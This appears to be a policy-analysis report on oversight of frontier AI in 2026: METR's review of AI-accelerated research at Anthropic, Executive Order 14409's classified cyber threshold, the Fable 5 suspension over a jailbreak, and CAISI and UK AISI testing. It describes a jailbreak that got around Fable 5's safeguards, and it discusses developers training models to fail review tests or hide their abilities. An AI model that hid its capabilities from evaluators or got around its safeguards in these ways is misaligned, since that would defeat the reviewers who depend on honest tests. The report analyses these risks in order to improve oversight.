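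In informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported for an earlier model a few months before. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and a faster individual doesn't speed up the whole company to the same degree. A company could produce eight times as much code, have staff who report being 12 times as productive, and improve its models only twice as fast. An evaluator should be most interested in the rate of model improvement, even though it is the smallest of the three increases.

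METR found no evidence that a major bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing capacity would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, since its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. Outsiders can't examine the reasoning because Anthropic redacted the analysis.

### Whether a doubling crosses the line

Anthropic's threshold falls in the middle of METR's range of 1.3 to 3, so the measurement can't show whether Anthropic has crossed it, even if AI caused all of the acceleration. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, but calls this judgment substantially uncertain.

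Such a share can be converted into a speed-up factor in at least three ways. If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 2, the simplest method adds AI's share of the increase to the old pace, which gives 1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8. If the causes multiply one another, as productivity gains often do, AI's factor is 2^0.8, or about 1.74. A third method compares Anthropic's current pace with what it would be today without AI. The other causes alone would have raised the pace to 1.2, so AI's factor is 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.67.

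| Method | AI's factor if progress is 1.3 times as fast | If twice as fast | If 3 times as fast | Total speed-up needed for AI's factor to reach 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add AI's share to the old pace | 1.24 | 1.80 | 2.60 | 2.25 |
| Treat the causes as multiplying | 1.23 | 1.74 | 2.41 | 2.38 |
| Compare with today's pace without AI | 1.23 | 1.67 | 2.14 | 2.67 |

At METR's central estimate, the speed-up attributable to AI is therefore a factor of about 1.7 to 1.8, below the threshold of two. It would reach two if the total speed-up were somewhere between 2.25 and 2.67, which METR's range allows.

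By contrast, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but describes the study as her colleagues' work, says in a comment quoted by thezvi that Anthropic appears to have already crossed the threshold. She could be right, because the table assumes that AI contributed nothing to the old pace, but Anthropic's staff were already using Claude during that period. If AI was already making their research 20% faster, the third method would give a factor of 2, which is exactly the threshold.

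So a modest assumption about how useful Claude was in 2024 and 2025 can change the answer. That makes the threshold a poor trigger unless Anthropic sets the baseline and the method of attribution in advance. Otherwise, the decision would depend on choices the company makes after seeing the data.

### Objections to the finding

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the test scores allow a smaller estimate. Mythos came from a much bigger training run, and bigger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. If METR allowed for that jump, Ord argues, the scores would show progress only about 1.4 times as fast. AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the scores aren't the main reason for METR's conclusion, just the part that Anthropic left unredacted. 80,000 Hours, which reports the exchange, adds that the redacted evidence made METR take the doubling more seriously. Shlegeris may well be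 right, but Ord can't check his reply without seeing that evidence.

METR gets 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. It offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. 80,000 Hours describes a third possibility, that Anthropic was catching up. A national-security reviewer would care which explanation is right, because a company that closes a gap with its rivals doesn't move the frontier much. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tested the finding against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

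Others object that spending explains the gains. According to Hyperdimensional, the skeptics included David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, both speaking for themselves. Some skeptics complained about a lack of rigor, and some observed that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing even faster than its models' abilities. METR's answer covers only training compute. Hyperdimensional points out that Anthropic also uses a great deal of inference compute, the capacity for running finished models, and that every frontier developer has expanded this capacity enormously since METR's baseline period.

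The objection is a good one, but it doesn't make AI's role smaller, because Anthropic's spending on inference compute for agents that write code and design experiments is how AI does the research. The objection matters more for predicting future progress. If the acceleration depends on buying ever more capacity for agents, it may fade when the budget stops growing, so a reviewer would want to see those budgets as well as the test scores.

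Hyperdimensional also asks who specifies the "well-specified tasks", and suggests that it is probably mostly human researchers. It distinguishes weak recursion, in which a technology helps people make better versions of itself, from strong recursion, in which the technology plans and builds its successor alone. It finds ample evidence of weak recursion at Anthropic and almost none of strong recursion, and METR's interviews support this view. But Anthropic's threshold depends only on speed, so the company could have crossed it even if Hyperdimensional is right.

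METR acknowledges that the index focuses on tasks that are easy to verify, which could exaggerate the real improvement, and that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR also lists reasons to suspect an underestimate, including signs that the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects, according to the German text of its report in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that METR's team had some disagreements about how to read the evidence.

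The redactions make all of these disputes harder to settle. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than would be ideal. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees the Responsible Scaling Policy, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defends them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He also promised that Anthropic would report on where it stands against its policy.

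His second reason deserves some weight. If METR is right that faster research is dangerous, publishing instructions for it could add to the danger. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's competitive position in the month it plans to sell shares, and outsiders can't tell which passages it removed for which reason.

### What a government reviewer would need

METR's review took two and a half people eleven weeks, or about half a year of one person's work. Even a small government office could staff a review of that size, but it would lack the necessary access, and it would need that access on better terms than METR had.

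METR conducted its review by invitation, and Anthropic could decline to show it things. A government reviewer would need a right to the company's training and computing records, including its spending on agents. thezvi endorses journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena might produce the unredacted report, but the two researchers who gave METR so much of their time might be much less forthcoming with an investigator. A standing duty to keep and hand over a fixed list of records would probably damage cooperation less than a one-off subpoena.

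The reviewer should also be able to test the unreleased models. METR's estimate depends heavily on Models 2, 3 and 4, and rerunning a random sample of the benchmarks on them would show whether Anthropic's scores can be reproduced.

The redactions should be less of a problem for a government than for METR. McCandlish argues against publication, and his reasons apply less strongly to sharing evidence with officials, who can be prosecuted for leaking trade secrets. A government could give the full evidence to a second team and ask it to make its own estimate before seeing the first team's. This would be worth the extra resources, since METR's own staff disagreed about what the evidence meant.

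A reviewer with access to only one company still couldn't tell whether that company was accelerating or catching up. The reviewer would also need comparable records from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others, with the index calculated the same way for each.

Evaluators may never be able to determine from records how much of the speed-up is due to AI. They would learn more from an experiment in which Anthropic withheld its newest model from randomly chosen research teams for a few weeks, then compared their progress with that of the other teams. The experiment would not measure any benefit that one team's work brings to another, and the teams without the model would lose time against competitors. Anthropic is unlikely to volunteer for this, so a government that wanted the answer might have to require the experiment or offer something in return.

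METR's review also ended on October 29, and Anthropic had finished training three models in the four months before that. Anthropic has separately committed to hosting embedded outside evaluators, who could follow the work as it happens. Without an embedded evaluator, a government office would need new figures at least every quarter, because at the pace METR estimates, a year between reviews would bring as much progress as two years did at the old rate.

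## Executive Order 14409 and the classified cyber threshold

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, created the main American scheme for reviewing frontier models before release. The scheme applies to models based on their hacking ability, not on research speed. The National Security Agency (NSA) sets a classified threshold for how good at hacking a model must be before the government asks to see it early. A model that meets the threshold is a covered frontier model, and its developer can refuse the request.

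Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used a separate legal power to force two of Anthropic's models offline.

### Mythos and the 90-day draft

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find highly complicated software flaws and work out how to exploit them. Anthropic says it has found thousands, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). The company thought the model's hacking abilities were too powerful for a broad release, so it gave access only to selected companies so that they could strengthen their defenses first. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) identifies this program as Project Glasswing. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that OpenAI then released GPT-5.5-Cyber, which added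 to the concern in Washington.

By May the White House had drafted an order. PPC Land's *Trump's AI cybersecurity order* (2026) reports that under the draft, developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 90 days before releasing it to trusted partners. Critics feared that such a long window would delay products or stop companies from sharing models with allied countries that run their own safety tests. Trump called off the signing on May 21. *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had lobbied him not to sign.

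The order Trump signed twelve days later cut the 90 days to 30. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), citing a source familiar with the talks, credits Sacks with shortening the window and with keeping the scheme voluntary when others wanted to make it mandatory. Axios also reports that Sacks and a White House economic official pushed for a clause against mandatory licensing. The May draft already contained that clause, so if they were responsible for it, they secured it before Trump called off the first signing.

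### What section 3 provides

The order (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026) gave officials 60 days to build a "classified benchmarking process", meaning secret tests of models' advanced cyber capabilities, and to determine the threshold at which a model is covered. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency share the work, but the Director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. Read strictly, that phrase refers only to setting the threshold, but Defense One takes it to include deciding which models meet it. Defense One is probably right, since somebody has to decide and the order names nobody else.

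In the same 60 days, officials had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. The developer can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners.

The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, which may come much earlier than the public release that press accounts often cite. Because the order says "up to" 30 days, a developer that gave officials access to its model for only a few hours would still comply.

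Another part of the order helps explain the emphasis on partners. It directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. The aim is to let defenders use the strongest models before attackers can. The arrangement is similar to Project Glasswing, except that the government helps choose the members.

Section 3 ends with a licensing clause, under which nothing in the section "shall be construed to authorize" mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting. An agency can't cite section 3 as its authority for a licensing scheme, but it keeps whatever powers it has under other laws, which section 5 of the order expressly preserves. Defense One describes the clause more broadly, as forbidding agencies to impose licensing on AI products.

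### One model from training to release

Suppose a developer trains a model from January to April, starts using it internally on May 1, and plans to release it to trusted partners on August 1 and to the public on September 1.

| Date | What the developer does | What section 3 provides |
|---|---|---|
| January to April | Trains the model | The developer may ask whether the model is covered |
| May 1 | Begins internal deployment | Nothing new; the developer may still ask |
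| July 2 | Prepares the partner release | Government access can begin, if the model is covered and the developer agrees |
| August 1 | Gives the model to partners | The government may have helped choose them |
| September 1 | Releases the model publicly | Nothing |
| Later | Updates the model, or learns that users can get around its safeguards | Nothing |

By July 2, the company's staff have been using the model for two months. Under the May draft, officials could have had access from May 3, almost as soon as the staff did. Thirty days is probably enough to run a prepared set of tests, but it leaves little time to investigate a surprising result. METR's review at Anthropic took eleven weeks, though it was a broader task.

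If the developer keeps the model for internal use, the 30-day period never starts. The developer could still ask whether the model is covered, but would have little reason to. An evaluator who relied on the order alone might never hear of a model that the developer used only for its own research.

The threshold also covers only cyber capabilities, so it would miss a model that was mediocre at hacking but could guide an amateur through making a pathogen. CAISI's separate agreements with developers can also cover biology, as can an accord on internal controls that six companies signed at the White House in September. But *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the accord as corporate self-policing.

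The threshold does not cover AI research automation either. A model that doubled the speed of its developer's research might well be covered anyway, because both research and hacking depend on skilled programming, but officials would be testing its hacking ability, not its effect on research. The order also gives them no right to see the developer's forecasts. It applies to models only once they are under development, and OpenAI's plan for 2028 concerns a system that may not exist yet.

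The order sets no consequences for a developer that declines to take part. The Congressional Research Service warned in July of gaps in coverage if major developers stayed out, if officials defined covered models too narrowly, or if the review was too short. Even with a willing developer, officials who found something alarming in July could only ask for a delay, because Section 3 gives them no power to impose one.

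### The Fable 5 suspension

Commerce did have such a power and used it almost at once. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general release, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to Glasswing partners. On the evening of June 12, Anthropic received a directive barring foreign nationals from using either model without an export license. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) notes that this applied even to the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

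The government therefore caused the suspension, although Anthropic chose how to comply. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed Commerce had sent the letter, and it calls the order unprecedented.

The reason was a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards, that Amazon researchers had found for Fable 5. The two sides disagree about how serious it was. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, administration officials say that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5. A senior official also accuses Anthropic of brushing off the government's concerns. A source close to the company replies that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within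 90 minutes.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a much smaller problem. The technique led Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

The published evidence favors Anthropic's account of how severe the jailbreak was. Anthropic named the models it tested, so anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison. Officials spoke to Fox Business anonymously, and Anthropic says the directive gave no specific details of the concern. This evidence does not show whether Anthropic responded slowly.

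Anthropic then trained a new classifier, an automated filter, that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops more harmless requests. The government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26. It lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the shutdown is hard to explain unless the officials who ordered it had other evidence or didn't ask CAISI first.

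Several sources told Fox Business that the government had warned Anthropic that this release would be the first test case for the executive order. The release came only a week after the signing, before officials had written the framework. Even so, Anthropic says that the US government, UK AISI and private testers had helped it spend thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Officials still learned of the jailbreak through another company within three days of release. To catch such problems, evaluators need a way to receive and check reports after release, however good the earlier testing was.

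The classified benchmark wouldn't have helped much either. It measures what a model can do, and by that measure Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are presumably equal. The dispute was about whether Fable 5's safeguards held, and whether breaking them gave an attacker anything new. Officials could have answered the second question quickly by running the same requests on models already on the market. Anthropic has since proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, to score jailbreaks on how much capability they add, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easy they are to use and how easy they are to find. With such a scale, both sides would at least know what evidence to bring to the first phone call.

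OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Chief executive Sam Altman said he did not object to extensive safety testing but didn't like "the government picking the customers". Under the section 3 framework, the government and developers choose partners together, so his complaint applies to the order as well as to the June request.

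### The unpublished framework

On August 3, the White House announced that it had finished the framework on time. It didn't disclose the document, the test metrics or when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the White House planned to brief companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta on August 4. Semafor expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way.

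Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework's text under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued four agencies on September 1. A White House spokesperson said that even unclassified parts weren't something to "broadcast" to everyone, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The government handed over 132 pages in September, but the AI critic Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the framework only "very partly".

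On October 30, the government withheld all 30 records (60 pages) it had found in response to a narrower request. Its list of the records shows that the framework is titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", is dated July 31 and is seven pages long, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). Officials withheld the framework under exemptions for classified information, information protected by another statute, and privileged government communications. Seven pages is too short for a full set of hacking tests, so the document presumably sets out the procedure. If so, officials could publish most of it without revealing the tests.

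There is no official list of participants. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or even say whether they took part. Altman volunteered in September that OpenAI had submitted Astra and found the process "productive". Anthropic promised in June to give the government early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, a broader category than hacking. Google and Meta were due to attend the August briefing, but that doesn't show either has submitted a model.

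It is also unclear how many developers the government wants to include. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency's deputy director said in August that it wants access to "all" AI models, but didn't name the participating companies. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* cites a Politico report that the vetting would cover only the most advanced products of American developers. If that report is right, a capable model from a Chinese developer would escape review even though attackers could use it against American hospitals and banks.

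The White House doesn't appear to have published anything more since then. Officials met the signatories of the September accord on December 3 and set dates for its audits and board reviews, but CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) mentions no plan to release the framework.

### A secret threshold or a published one

There are good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. A developer that knew the tasks and the pass mark could try to avoid review by training its model to fail a few tasks, or by stopping improvements just below the mark. Even an honest developer might spoil the tests by letting the answers into its training data. A list of tasks would also show foreign governments which attacks worry American officials most, and perhaps which ones the NSA can already carry out.

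Semafor's columnist doubts that anyone can certify a model as safe yet. He thinks the real value of the scheme is to give the government a head start on offensive and defensive hacking, which it would want to keep private anyway. He may be right, but that would make the scheme closer to intelligence gathering than to safety review. A review meant mainly to inform the NSA would give a company or a hospital little assurance.

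Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* accepts that officials should hide details that could help an attacker, but argues that there is no reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one. It warns that people will suspect favoritism when they can't see why officials approved one model and stopped another. That suspicion is plausible because in March, three months before the Fable 5 suspension, the Defense Secretary had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company was fighting the label in court. Outsiders can't tell whether that dispute affected the decision in June.

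Developers also need to know the threshold to plan. Without it, a developer can't tell whether its next model will be covered, and by the time it can ask, it may have spent heavily on training and promised customers a release date. The burden is heaviest on companies that haven't seen the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview.

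The NSA's threshold is especially unhelpful for reviewing stated trajectories because it is secret, so developers can't publicly forecast when they will reach it. By contrast, Anthropic could warn investors that it might soon meet its own definition of accelerated research, and outsiders could then argue about whether it had.

The strongest objection is that nobody outside a small group would notice if a benchmark were too easy or missed a new style of attack. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the Director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes.

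The Federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as independent assessors. These centers already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, which would make it easier to see whether officials were favoring particular companies.

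This is a sensible plan, although the centers would be more independent of the developers than of the government. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, and a laboratory that depends on the department's contracts may hesitate to tell the NSA that its benchmark is bad. The department could reduce this problem by having two centers assess the benchmark separately and send their findings to Congress's intelligence committees as well as to the NSA.

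A published definition of the threshold would help developers plan, which outside assessors would not. OpenAI's cyber threshold is a useful precedent, since its definition of Critical is public but reveals none of the tests. The NSA could publish a similar one-sentence definition and keep its tasks, scores and pass mark classified. A developer could still try to hide its model's abilities, but it would have to do so without knowing what the tests contain.

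### The charge of de facto licensing

Protect Democracy's lawsuit calls the scheme a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* (Berg, 2026). *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026), published in Lawfare, makes a similar charge.

A developer can skip the review and release its model without breaking any rule, so the order itself isn't licensing. The charge that it amounts to licensing depends on how officials use their other powers, and events in June give that charge real support. Ten days after Trump signed a clause against licensing, the Commerce Department made access to two models depend on a license. When the department relented, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Though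 no order required it to, OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the government's request. It complained that such oversight "should not become the long-term default", according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026).

But all of this happened before the framework existed. A settled procedure could make sudden orders less likely, and the one developer known to have submitted a model since then went on to release it. Better evidence would come from a developer that openly declined the review and then released a powerful model. If officials took no action against that developer, the scheme would be as voluntary as the order claims. No such case is public, which could mean that developers find the review useful or that they fear how officials would respond if they declined.

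In the meantime, developers have some of the burdens of licensing without its protections. Under a licensing law, they would normally know the standard, officials would have a deadline, and companies could appeal. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the controls on Fable 5 but said the administration's stumbles on AI policy over the past two years showed the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", CyberScoop reports. In its statement on the suspension, Anthropic supported a government power to block unsafe deployments, provided that a statute sets out a transparent and fair process for using it.

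Conner also asks whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The order doesn't mention allied evaluators, so it is unclear whether they could count as trusted partners. The June directive was harsher, because its ban on all foreign nationals would on its face have excluded UK AISI's testers, who had examined Fable 5 weeks earlier. If the framework gives American officials first access and a say in who gets access next, UK AISI may need the US government's consent as well as the developer's to test American models.

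## How the US and UK government institutes test models and trends

The NSA keeps its hacking benchmark secret, so most of what outsiders know about government testing comes from two civilian institutes, CAISI and UK AISI. They test existing models, which doesn't help directly with a forecast about 2028. But repeated tests show a trend that an evaluator can compare with the dates in a developer's plan.

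### CAISI's agreements with five developers

CAISI announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. It has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI*. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

NIST's May announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, describes the terms only broadly. CAISI can test models before and after public release. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. CAISI can also test a model that its developer may never release, provided the developer offers it. Executive Order 14409 is narrower in this respect, because its 30-day access period depends on a planned release to partners.

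The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. The announcement gives no reason, but presumably this lets officials use secret knowledge of weapons or attacks without revealing it to the company. Staff from other agencies may take part in evaluations, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. CAISI needs their help because its $10 million budget is too small to hire specialists in every kind of weapon.

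NIST mentions no minimum testing period and no consequence for an alarming result. It expects the agreements to encourage "voluntary product improvements", so the developer decides how to respond.

### Why testers want the safeguards off

According to NIST, developers frequently provide CAISI with versions of their models that have reduced safeguards or none. A released model normally refuses dangerous requests, and separate filters catch some of what the refusals miss. If a tester asks a released model to attack a network and it refuses, the tester learns that the safeguards worked on that request, but not whether the model could have carried out the attack.

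The ability to test a model without its safeguards matters because safeguards fail. Amazon's researchers found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards within three days of its release. A thief could also steal a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves, then run the model without the developer's filters and retrain it to stop refusing requests. A test without safeguards estimates what the model could do in these cases. It also helps evaluators judge internal deployment, since a developer's staff may work with fewer filters than its customers do.

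The drawback is that the result doesn't describe the product customers use. A model might be excellent at hacking and still be fairly safe to sell because its safeguards work. Evaluators therefore need to test the safeguards separately, and should say which version of the model produced each result. In the Fable 5 dispute, the safeguards test was the one that mattered.

### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

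CAISI can test an open-weight model without an agreement with the developer, because the weights are already public. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and published the results on May 1 in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*.

The evaluation used nine benchmarks in five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI committed to the benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. Two benchmarks used tasks that aren't public. One was PortBench, CAISI's own test of whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language, and the other was a restricted set of puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, the ARC Prize Foundation's test of abstract reasoning. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on a public science test to check that it had set the model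 up correctly.

To combine the scores, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations called item response theory. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. CAISI put abilities on a scale where every additional 200 points triples the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, scored 1260. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 12, so GPT-5.5 would solve roughly 93% of the tasks on which V4 Pro had an even chance.

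CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, roughly level with GPT-5. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, it was level with models only two months old. The one score that CAISI reproduced was genuine, so the difference probably comes mostly from which tests each side chose. V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one mathematics contest, but on PortBench V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. An evaluator who only checked that a developer's published scores were accurate would have missed this gap.

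The evidence on hacking is weaker than the evidence for the overall finding. V4 Pro scored 32% on the only hacking benchmark, against GPT-5.5's 71%, but CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score from a subset of the challenges. The eight-month lag is also an average over five equally weighted fields, so a model could trail by eight months overall but by much less in hacking.

UK AISI's later results suggest that this is roughly what happened. In July the institute estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. On a set of 70 separate tasks, V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was about five months older, but on a long simulated attack it did worse than the even older Claude Sonnet 4.5. The relevant lag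 therefore depends on whether an attacker needs help with single steps or wants a model to run the whole operation.

Defenders can also use the size of the lag to estimate how long they have before anyone can download an ability that a developer now keeps behind safeguards. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre puts the lag at four to six months. He expects open models to match the hacking ability of OpenAI's Astra during 2027, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

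Price matters too, because it affects how many people can afford to run the model. V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American match, on five of seven benchmarks. In 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* had found that DeepSeek's models cost more and performed worse than American ones.

### The halt to CAISI's public reports

About a month after the DeepSeek evaluation came out, officials told CAISI to stop publishing, according to unnamed people familiar with the matter cited in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times. They said that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among those who gave the instruction, and that it applied while the government implemented Executive Order 14409. The White House statement quoted in the story neither confirmed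 nor denied the instruction.

Later evidence makes it fairly certain that the halt happened, but not who ordered it. On June 30, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked Cairncross and the White House science adviser to let CAISI publish where possible. His letter, in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), cites "reports" of the halt, so it isn't independent confirmation. But in November the Associated Press stated as fact that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. Officials had finished the order's testing framework by then, so the halt had outlasted at least that part of the work.

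The Journal's sources also said that White House officials had CAISI take down its May announcement about Google, Microsoft and xAI. The text remains in NIST's email bulletin.

CAISI kept testing in private. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June suspension, with little effect on the decision. It also notes that the safety reports for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. CAISI may have found vulnerabilities that are classified or that the developers left out. But it has less than a third of UK AISI's staff and has lost two directors since April. Officials recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press. Some critics fear that politics will influence its findings,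 while others hope the connection will bring it more money and attention.

Officials have good reason to withhold some results, especially about unreleased American models or methods of attack. But the DeepSeek evaluation covered a model that anyone could download, and it revealed little that would help an attacker. It also let outsiders check CAISI's reasoning, including the weakness in the hacking score. Since the halt, the public has had to learn CAISI's views from others, as when Anthropic reported that CAISI thought Fable 5's new safeguards were strong.

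### How UK AISI measures a trend

An ordinary test score is a poor measure of long-term progress because it can't go above 100%. UK AISI instead estimates time horizons, which measure ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete.

UK AISI measures the length of a hacking task by how long it takes a human expert. It timed experts on more than a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. To test a model, it runs the model on every task, records how often it succeeds at each length, and calculates the length at which it would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

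The 16 minutes is how long the work takes a person, not how long Sonnet 4.5 spent on it. An agent might finish the same work in two minutes or take far longer than the person would. The figure applies only to tasks like the ones in the test.

An agent's measured time horizon depends heavily on the success rate the evaluator requires. Suppose that doubling the length of a task halves an agent's odds of success, and that the agent succeeds half the time on four-hour tasks. Its odds are then 1 to 1 at four hours, 2 to 1 at two hours and 4 to 1, or 80%, at one hour. The same agent therefore has a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of one hour. The 80% horizon is more useful for judging whether an attacker could depend on the model, while the 50% horizon is better for early warning, because an attacker who can try many times doesn't need a reliable tool.

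UK AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare old and new models fairly. The limit understates what the newest models can do, since they benefit most from more tokens. Without it, they succeed so often that UK AISI can't calculate a horizon.

UK AISI estimates the trend by fitting an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon doubled every eight months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. Leaving out any single model kept the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the faster rate didn't depend on any one model. UK AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's figures for software tasks, a related but broader category.

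Then Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially outperformed both trends. In May, UK AISI said it couldn't tell whether their results were an isolated jump or part of a faster trend.

### Results on simulated networks

UK AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks where an attack takes many connected steps. One range, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The first version of Mythos Preview that UK AISI tested completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version completed it in 6 of 10, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

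With only ten attempts each, luck could easily explain a difference of three. The newer version also completed a second range, which no model had solved before, in 3 of its 10 attempts, and this is better evidence of improvement. Both versions had the same product name, so evaluators who start a review only when a developer announces a new model would have missed the change.

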